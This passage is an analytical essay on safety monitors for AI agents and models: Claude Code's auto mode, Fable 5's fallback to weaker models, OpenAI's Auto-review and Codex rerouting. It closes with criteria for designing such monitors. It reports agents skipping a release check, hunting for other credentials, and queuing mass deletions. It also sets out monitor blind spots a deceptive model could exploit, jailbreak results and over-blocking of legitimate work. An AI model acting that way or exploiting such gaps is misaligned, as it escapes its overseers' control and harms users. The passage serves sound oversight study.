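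The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which could hide a higher overall rate of serious harm in auto mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions attract attention. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so outsiders can't rule this out.

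Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests. It also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recordings of agents' work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret until the retest, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the examples.

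### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on much harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the user's goal was clear but its exact limits were not. The classifier reviewed 160 actions. It missed 70.3% of those that went too far and falsely blocked 31.9% of the rest. The miss rate was 81% when the researchers included actions that auto mode allows without review. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload and do not regard the results as contradictory.

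Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks in November with a recent version. The classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went too far (46%) and 19 of the 52 that didn't (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions under the same conditions, it blocked 14 one time and 8 another.

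Most of these misses happened because the classifier hadn't been given the rule. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Across the three coding agents in the study, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. A careful human who didn't know the rules would probably have approved many of those actions too.

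Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. Better information improved both rates, whereas adjusting a threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they never tried to go beyond what it allowed, and the share of tasks that Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while real users will forget things.

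These results also show that an average false-alarm rate can be misleading, because the rate can be 0.4% across ordinary coding but about 37% on a particular kind of work. At the higher rate, someone who asks for ten deletions or restarts has a 99% chance of at least one false block, if the blocks are independent.

A monitor that stops working can look like a better one. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Misses on the 24 actions fell from 10 to 1, but false blocks on 224 harmless actions from a different set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

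Blocking by default when the monitor fails is reasonable if a missed danger could be severe, but the operator needs to know about the failure. Anthropic excludes some of these failures from the limits of 3 and 20 blocks so that a broken classifier does not count against the agent. It has also been moving the review to its own servers. Anthropic says that since November, in some setups where the server cannot check an action, Claude Code asks the user or denies the action. Yang and colleagues tested the classifier that Claude Code calls from the user's machine, so the server's error rates may differ.

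### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks network access. It asks for permission when it needs to go beyond those limits. Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends that request to a separate agent instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

The sandbox greatly reduces how much the monitor has to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Auto-review denied seven of the other 720 and approved the rest. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At that rate, a run of 200 actions has about a 13% chance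 of at least one denial, because only about 14 of the actions need review.

Like the first version of auto mode, Auto-review gives the agent a reason for each denial and stops the run after repeated denials. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. That isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real cases. Auto-review also denied 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved, though some of those denials may have been correct, since users approve requests without reading them.

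Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks were even harder for Codex than for Claude Code. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of the 84 actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 12 of the 116 acceptable ones, so it blocked a slightly larger share of the acceptable actions (10%) than of the bad ones (7%). Stating the limits reduced its miss rate to between 20% and 26%.

Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of how well the two products resist hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, found that 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the difference came from the models themselves. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review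 by the time Anthropic published the results.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, and the reviewer receives no requests for actions inside the sandbox. For that risk they recommend other monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic designed its classifier to ignore.

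## Claude Fable 5's fallback: weakening the model instead of refusing

When auto mode blocks an action, the same model continues the task, whereas fallback switches to a different model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that check every request for signs of misuse. If one flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

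### What a weaker answer saves

A fallback usually gives the user a decent answer, where a refusal would give them nothing. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 100 to the user and one from Opus is worth 80. With the fallback, a false alarm loses the user 20 instead of 100, so the developer can cause five times as many false alarms for the same total loss.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

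Attackers also get the weaker model's answer, so fallback withholds only the extra capability Fable has over Opus. That is enough if the danger comes from that extra capability. Switching to Opus protects nobody if Opus can do the task equally well and its own safeguards allow it.

A student asking how cells divide loses little from the fallback, but a researcher looking for a new hypothesis may lose a lot. Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5, which is Fable's underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

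### When the model changes partway through a task

An agent halfway through a long job is in a worse position than a chat user, who can read the notice and decide what to do. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when a classifier interrupts Fable while it is writing, Anthropic's automatic fallback has Opus continue from the partial output. Developers who handle the switch themselves have to remove any half-written tool call, because software can't parse it. They also have to remove Fable's reasoning, which would break the next request, so Opus takes over the work without it.

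The switch also outlasts the request that caused it. The flagged text stays in the conversation, so sending it to Fable again would trigger another block, and later turns therefore go straight to Opus. Suppose each request has an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged. In a chat of 20 requests, the chance of a fallback is just under 5%. In an agent run of 200 requests, it is 39%. Request number k goes to Opus if any of the first k requests triggered a flag, which has a probability of:

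1 − 0.9975ᵏ

A classifier that flags one request in 400 moves about 21% of the work to the weaker model, averaged over the 200 requests.

The classifiers can trigger a switch even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check files, search results and the model's stored memory. An agent that opens a log containing attack code could therefore be switched to a weaker model for the rest of the job, and someone might plant such text to cause the switch.

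When several agents share a job, only the agent that receives the block switches models. The finished work may then come from two models of different ability, and the developer has to log which model answered each request to know which model did which part.

Developers who connect to Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to turn fallback on for every request. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal with the status code that normally means success, and a program that checks only for error codes could treat an unfinished answer as a finished one. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn automatic switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. In an unattended job, that pause stops the work, possibly at a bad moment.

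### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, this one applied without notifying the user. It covered some requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model across many computers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original wording of the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. Under that wording, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes this as quiet rerouting to a lesser model, but the system card explicitly ruled out switching models.

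Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban this way would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

Anthropic dropped the policy after two days. On 11 June it apologised, called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

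Anthropic had hidden the restriction because people can probe a visible one. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the request was caught and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, a classifier has to block many similar requests too. Blocking that broadly takes time to get right and catches more harmless requests. Anthropic thought a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which would let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

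Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on AI development requests entirely.

Hiding the safeguard may have reduced the number of false alarms, but it made each one worse. A user who sees no notice doesn't know to rephrase the request, try another model or complain, and might spend a week looking for a fault in training code that the weakened model couldn't write properly. Without those complaints, Anthropic would have lost one of its ways of finding mistakes, and outsiders could hardly have checked whether false alarms were rare. Any AI researcher who got a poor answer would also have had to wonder whether the cause was an ordinary error or the safeguard, so the doubt would have spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic.

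Anthropic hid the safeguard that also protected it from competitors but made its biology and cybersecurity safeguards visible from the start, even though hiding a safeguard is easiest to justify when the user is building a weapon. In that case, a subtly worse answer might waste months of the person's time.

### Suspension, and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

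Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

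The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. According to Anthropic, the fallback model could already do what these extra flags are meant to prevent. The argument for accepting the false alarms is that a bypass that reaches only the safety margin today may lead to a more serious one later. They also burdened most users much less than the suspension, which had left everyone without Fable for more than two weeks.

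After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which they should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), which they should also block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
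- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, which they should often allow, although they block "a large fraction" as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow.

The list affects what counts as a false alarm. A penetration tester with a signed contract is doing harmless work, but Anthropic intends the classifier to block it, so a false-positive rate measured against this policy would leave such cases out. If the classifiers blocked 100 harmless requests, 70 from authorised testers and 30 from people debugging code, only the 30 would count as mistakes.

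### The biology update

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that beneficial and harmful research often look alike. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released Fable with a crude one.

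That is a reasonable defence, because without the crude filter nobody, including biologists, would have had Fable in June, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays crude.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

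Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

Anthropic's main figures all have different denominators:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Share of Fable 5 sessions with any fallback, at launch |
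| About 0.03% | Share of traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect |
| Over 99% | Share of cases in which the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report |
| About 85% | Reduction in the number of biology-related fallbacks in August |

The 85% reduction in August applies to biology fallbacks, so fallbacks as a whole didn't necessarily fall by that much. If 4% of sessions had a fallback and half of those were about biology, the update would have lowered the total to 2.3% of sessions. The reduction also doesn't mean that Fable now answers 85% of biology questions, since that depends on how many it answered before.

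Some users can also get the fallback far more often than the 5% average. If biologists and security researchers account for 4% of sessions and all of their sessions fall back, the average can still be under 5%, but the model is useless for their work. In a complaint that appears in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, a security researcher reported that every question about software security went to Opus 4.8. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with Anthropic's average.

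### Fallback by the end of 2026

Anthropic has since extended fallback to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass requests for exploits and penetration testing to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also passes dual-use biology and some AI development requests to Opus 5. Attempts to extract either model's reasoning are refused outright.

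To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It charges for blocks by the biology, distillation and AI development classifiers, which had the lowest false-positive rates as of September. Blocks by the cybersecurity classifier remain free, which suggests that it still makes more mistakes than the others. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the biology classifier may have to pay for both the blocked request and the weaker answer.

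The current version is Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The launch figure of 5% predates the stricter cybersecurity classifier, the biology update and two new versions of the model, so it is a poor estimate of how often fallbacks happen in December.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

OpenAI had used a similar veto four months before Fable. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) warned that the company might route requests that posed an elevated cybersecurity risk away from its new coding model to the less capable GPT-5.2.

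OpenAI had announced its rerouting policy publicly, but some users got no notice when they were switched to another model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. It happened again after they had verified their identity with OpenAI. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user quoted a statement that OpenAI planned to add notifications to all its Codex products. Until those arrived, the rerouting was in practice hidden from anyone who didn't read the logs.

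According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex displayed a notice by April. Vaughan describes dozens of reports of false alarms, including one from a user who was reorganising the interface of their own program. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, a harsher measure than Anthropic's switch, which lasts for one conversation. These reports don't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how many users had no trouble or how many correct flags went unreported.

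OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) does report error rates from a difficult test. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to judge how dangerous it is. It tested the reasoning model on borderline cases and on attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The model missed 22.2% of the dangerous user prompts and 11.2% of the dangerous responses. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous.

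Suppose the test had 1,000 responses, 100 of them dangerous. The monitor would catch about 89 of these. Because 24.1% of its flags are correct, it would also flag about 280 of the 900 harmless responses, a false-alarm rate of 31%. The rate on ordinary coding should be far lower, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.

OpenAI accepted these false alarms to reduce misses, but it also lists them as a security risk. Each one gives OpenAI's reviewers and automated systems more to examine, which can delay the detection of a real attacker.

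OpenAI has since tried other responses. For some GPT-5.6 models, it runs an extra check while the user waits, then shows the answer if it passes. The user can choose to retry with a faster and weaker model, but this control never switches models without telling the user. A false alarm then delays the answer instead of making it worse. Too many flagged requests can still lead to extra checks on the whole account, including on questions unrelated to security or biology.

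According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke API access to a model when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can cut off the entire organisation.

### Trusted access

A classifier often can't tell from a request whether the person means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from a thief who has stolen the code. Both companies therefore relax some restrictions for people and organisations they have vetted. Knowing who is asking can reduce false alarms without letting more attackers through, much as stating the limits of a task lowered both error rates in Claude Code.

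Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also has verification programmes that loosen restrictions on some models for security and life sciences work. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams, but requires separate approval for its most permissive models.

These schemes help only the people who can join them. Anthropic's life sciences programme verifies organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may be unable to join. Its security programme doesn't yet cover Opus 5.5. Approval also takes time, which a defender in the middle of an attack may not have. Some malicious users may also pass the vetting, as OpenAI acknowledges, and they would then have a more capable model with fewer restrictions.

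### What the companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how well their safeguards resist misuse. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable harmful single requests, and Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known methods of bypassing safeguards. Anthropic also offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and over 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours while attacking GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, and the same institute found another in about ten hours. Anthropic's safeguards look stronger on these figures, though the rules and testers differed.

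None of this measures how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Most would-be attackers presumably give up or use another model, and there is no record of weapons that were never built. The harm to legitimate users is easier to observe, but the published figures mostly count interventions, not the work people lost because of them.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends heavily on these missing numbers. Suppose a biology filter causes 10 million needless fallbacks a year, each costing the user $2 in time or quality, for a total of $20 million. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 50,000. But $2 is far too low for a laboratory whose new drug reaches patients months late. If delays to research add $2 billion a year in losses, the filter has to lower the chance by about 1 in 500.

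The case for cybersecurity filters weakens as other models catch up. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software, would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Filtering such a task now would inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers, so Anthropic would need to keep removing restrictions as well as adding them.

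The companies could measure the harm to legitimate users much better than they have. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. It could have biologists and security experts grade a random sample of fallbacks, then publish the share that were needless and how much worse the weaker model's answers were.

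## Criteria for a monitor that may halt or degrade an AI agent

A developer who plans to let a monitor interrupt an AI agent can take eight criteria from these cases. The criteria sometimes conflict. For instance, waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to recover.

### Name the safe state and test it

Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions during the San Francisco blackout because their designers had treated waiting as safe. Waiting is reasonable for one car that gets a prompt answer, but not when a whole fleet is waiting and answers are slow. Before giving a monitor the power to stop an agent, the developer should list the points at which the agent can safely stop, then test that list by interrupting the agent at every step in rehearsals.

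The test should check again a few hours later. An agent that pauses while holding a lock on a database table has changed nothing, but every customer request that needs the table has to wait until somebody releases the lock.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this problem. Some safe regions are so narrow that the slightest disturbance pushes the system out, so designers should look for a wider one or a backup controller that steers the system back. For a paused agent, the disturbance could be an expired password or a colleague who restarts the server.

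An open-ended agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list every safe stopping point in advance. It is more practical to define a few checkpoints, with a short, tested route back to the nearest one. The route should be short because a longer simulated recovery is more sensitive to errors, as Hobbs and colleagues note of physical systems. Sometimes no safe state exists, such as after an agent has emailed a customer a promise, and the developer can only choose the least harmful place to stop.

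### Act late, but before anything irreversible

F-16 pilots accepted Auto GCAS largely because it waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Waiting also makes sense for monitors of AI agents, because the agents that Duan and colleagues studied fixed about half their errors without help. But seconds are a poor measure of how long to wait, because an agent can spend an hour planning a deletion without doing any harm and then delete everything in a second.

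Anthropic describes a long Claude Code session, run by its own staff, in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units that run software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An alarm would probably have been premature while Claude was still looking through the cluster, but after the first command it would have been too late to save some of the jobs.

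This approach works poorly when harm builds up in small steps. If an agent leaks a customer list one row at a time, no single step looks worse than the one before, so the monitor needs a limit on the total, just as MCAS needed one.

A monitor also works poorly when it needs a lot of evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared simple thresholds with methods that accumulate evidence over a whole run. On maths problems, the thresholds flagged wrong answers after about half the steps. The accumulating methods caught more of them, but much later. Late detection is fine for a maths answer that nobody has used yet, but a monitor has to catch a deletion before it happens.

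### Use the mildest response that removes the danger

Claude Code usually recovers from a false alarm with one retry, because auto mode blocks a single action and lets the agent continue. Stronger responses cost more when the alarm is false:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | A retry | The agent looks for another route to the same harm |
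| Pause | Delay, and any locks the agent holds | The harm grows during the wait |
| Hand over to a human | A reviewer's time | Nobody is free, or the reviewer lacks context |
| Degrade to a weaker model | Worse work for the rest of the job | The weaker model can do the same harm |
| Terminate | The run, and possibly a half-finished change | The stopping point is itself unsafe |

The order is only a rough guide. Switching to a weaker model halfway through a delicate job could do more damage than pausing, while terminating an agent that has only read files loses very little.

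Mild responses fail against an agent that tries to get around blocks. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials. An attempt to get around a block is a good reason for a stronger response. Repeated blocks alone are a weaker reason, because the monitor may be blocking harmless actions.

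### Set a false-alarm budget from the costs

Suppose an alarm has a probability q of being right. Let B be the harm that an intervention averts when the alarm is right, and C the cost of intervening when it is wrong. Intervening gains qB on average and loses (1 − q)C, so it is worthwhile if:

qB > (1 − q)C

Adding qC to both sides and dividing by B + C gives:

q > C / (B + C)

For auto mode, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, so the classifier caught 83% of dangerous actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier then blocks an average of 0.83 dangerous ones and 9,999 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones:

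q = 0.83 / (0.83 + 40) ≈ 2%

There are about 48 false blocks for every correct one, so blocking does more good than harm only if the harm prevented by a correct block is more than about 48 times the harm caused by a false one.

If a false block forces a one-minute retry, a correct block has to prevent at least 48 minutes' worth of damage, which most destructive commands would easily exceed. At the same classifier accuracy, that threshold rises to 193 hours' worth, or almost five working weeks, if a false block ends the run and wastes four hours of work.

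The miss rate has little effect on this ratio. Anthropic's small sample is consistent with a true miss rate from 9% to 30%, which would give a ratio between 44 and 57. The share of dangerous actions matters far more. The ratio falls to about 5 if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and rises to about 480 if one in 100,000 is. Developers therefore need to estimate how often their own agents attempt something dangerous before they adopt another company's threshold.

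A developer deciding how strict to make a monitor should compare the extra false blocks with the extra catches. Using auto mode's first check alone would catch 0.93 dangerous actions per 10,000 actions instead of 0.83, but it would raise false blocks from 40 to 850. That is about 7,800 more false blocks for each additional catch. If retrying after a false block takes one minute, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if each additional catch prevents about 130 hours' worth of damage.

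The same rule gives a maximum false-alarm rate when B and C are known. If the harm is 100 times as bad as a false block, the maximum is 0.83%. If it is 10 times as bad, the maximum is 0.083%, and auto mode would do more harm than good.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates of B and C, and it adds up losses that may fall on different people. A company might gain from a strict monitor while its customers bear most of the delays.

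#### Statistical bounds

Recent methods can choose an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget. Schirmer and colleagues start with n past runs that already carry the label "safe". For each possible threshold, they count the number k of these runs that would have triggered an alarm. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. If ε is 1% and there are 999 safe past runs, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms on those runs. This keeps the false-alarm rate on new runs within the limit on average, but an unlucky sample of past runs can produce a threshold whose rate is above the limit.

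A stricter version limits the chance of such bad luck. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, bound the share α of successful runs in which the monitor ever raises an alarm, and allow a probability δ that the bound fails. The chance that n successful runs all miss the highest-scoring fraction α is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be no more than δ. The number of successful runs must therefore satisfy:

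n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The developer needs 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and 748 to be equally confident that it is at most 0.4%. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

This bound covers a whole run, which is the right unit if an alarm ends the run. The same rate per action would be much worse, because a long run contains many actions.

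Setting the threshold this way can prevent many false alarms. On one set of questions, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. Treating the verifier's raw scores as probabilities stopped 60% of successful runs and caught 84% of failing ones. Their method stopped 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failing ones.

Developers have to check which error a method bounds. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) bounds unnecessary interventions, while *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, bounds the share of all actions that are both harmful and allowed. *CORA* suggests a limit of 1%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never blocks anything meets that limit.

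A bound on harm also doesn't limit false alarms. *G-CARB* (2026) sets a budget for the harm an agent may do. In a small test of the software, it stopped 22 of 48 runs under attack (46%) and 7 of 16 runs with no attack (44%). The researchers chose these runs to check that the system worked, so the figures don't estimate its error rates in normal use.

Adjusting a monitor's threshold can't make up for a poor signal. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms in about 30% of correct maths solutions, a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while a monitor based on how confident the model that wrote the solutions was in its words caught only about half.

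All these bounds assume future runs resemble past ones. A new model, a new kind of task, or an attacker looking for inputs the monitor handles badly can break that assumption. The bounds are also averages, so a monitor can stay within its limit overall while blocking a third of all legitimate deletions. Calibrating each kind of work separately would fix this, but at a 0.4% limit, each kind would need its own 748 successful runs.

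### Check the monitor's inputs and plan for its failure

Qantas Flight 72 dived because its computers acted on a false reading that two other sensors contradicted. An AI monitor can make a similar mistake if it gets its information from the agent it is checking.

Zheng and colleagues tested a check that blocks a database write if the record has changed since the agent read it. In one setup, the agent supplied the version number of the record it had read. Small models often gave the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the changed record, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the software recorded the version number itself. The models' stated confidence distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones no better than chance.

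The developer also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks. Auto GCAS can switch itself off because a pilot is usually flying. An unattended agent has nobody to take over, so risky actions should usually wait while harmless ones continue. But if the agent is halfway through a change, blocking everything can also block the repair. The operator also needs to know that the monitor has failed.

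More checks are not always better, since each can introduce errors of its own, as the A330's 1.2-second hold did.

### Keep stops within the reviewers' capacity

Waymo's remote workers kept up with confirmation requests until a blackout caused hundreds of cars to send them at once. A company with many agents can also receive more simultaneous requests than its staff can handle.

Suppose 500 agents each take 60 reviewed actions an hour, and the monitor falsely blocks 0.4% of them, or 120 an hour. If a human spends three minutes on each block, the company needs six reviewers working without breaks. If the agents resolve 95% of the blocks themselves, the rest take one reviewer 18 minutes an hour.

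Now suppose the company moves its files to a new storage service that the monitor doesn't recognise, and the monitor blocks 10% of all actions, or 3,000 an hour. Even if the agents still resolved 95% of these blocks, the remaining 150 would need seven and a half hours of review every hour. Because the blocks all have the same cause, the reviewer should be able to settle them with one decision.

Like Anthropic's testers, reviewers also pay less attention as the prompts add up, so a short queue may just mean that they are approving everything.

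When a monitor reaches its limit on reviews, it must not approve further actions automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger alarms with harmless actions until the limit was reached, then send the dangerous one. It is safer to have agents finish their current step and wait at a checkpoint, with the stops staggered so that they don't all leave work unfinished at once. *G-CARB* acknowledges that needless stops can shift work to human operators, but its experiments didn't measure what happened after the handover.

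### Make interventions visible, logged and open to appeal

People affected by Fable 5's hidden limits couldn't complain about a restriction they didn't know had been applied. Auto GCAS, by contrast, must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and record data about each one, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A monitor of AI agents should give the responsible human a similar record, with enough detail to reconstruct the decision.

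The agent also needs an explanation when the monitor blocks an action. Zheng and colleagues found that agents rarely repeated a blocked action once they knew which condition had failed, but simpler changes produced most of the improvement. Giving agents current data instead of a possibly outdated copy cut the rate of unsafe retries from 48.2% to 26.6%, and also telling them that a safety condition had failed cut it to 5.2%.

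An appeal is useful only if somebody has the authority to lift the block quickly and correct its cause, so that the same block doesn't happen again.

Detailed explanations can help an attacker find the monitor's weak points. When the monitor flags a possible attack, it can send a brief refusal to the agent and the full explanation to the human in charge.

### Test the monitor against doing nothing

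Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that predicted failures well but lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points. Only a comparison with unmonitored runs could have revealed the drop.

The comparison has to count the successful work a monitor stops as well as what it saves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, trained a monitor to stop a coding agent when it showed signs of failure, such as repeated failed actions. Without the monitor, the agent solved 22 of 120 problems. The monitor stopped 29 failing runs and 3 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text the model processes) but reduced the number of solved problems to 19. That is a good trade if the saved computation can go to other problems, but not if each unsolved problem has serious consequences. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere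 from about 3% to 35%.

On a set of maths problems, Sadhuka and colleagues' monitor saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. On another dataset, the monitor kept up to 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens.

A developer can first run the monitor without letting it intervene and record when it would have done so. This measures false alarms safely, but it can't show how the agent would react to an interruption. To learn that, the developer has to let the monitor intervene in some randomly chosen runs and not in others.

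Random trials are unacceptable when a miss could be disastrous and slow when danger is rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, it takes about 500,000 actions to collect 50 examples. Developers then have to rely on simulations and artificial attacks, which may not resemble the real danger.

### An agent migrating a live database

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customers' addresses to a new table while the shop stays open. The agent creates the new table and changes the shop's software to write to both tables. It then copies the two million existing addresses in batches, switches the software to read from the new table, and deletes the old table.

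Only the deletion is irreversible. The safe state is when the software writes to both tables, because the agent can then stop for days and the only effects are some extra storage use and slightly slower writes. If the agent stops in the middle of a batch, the database discards that batch. The developer should confirm all this on a copy of the database by stopping the agent at each step and checking that customers can still place orders.

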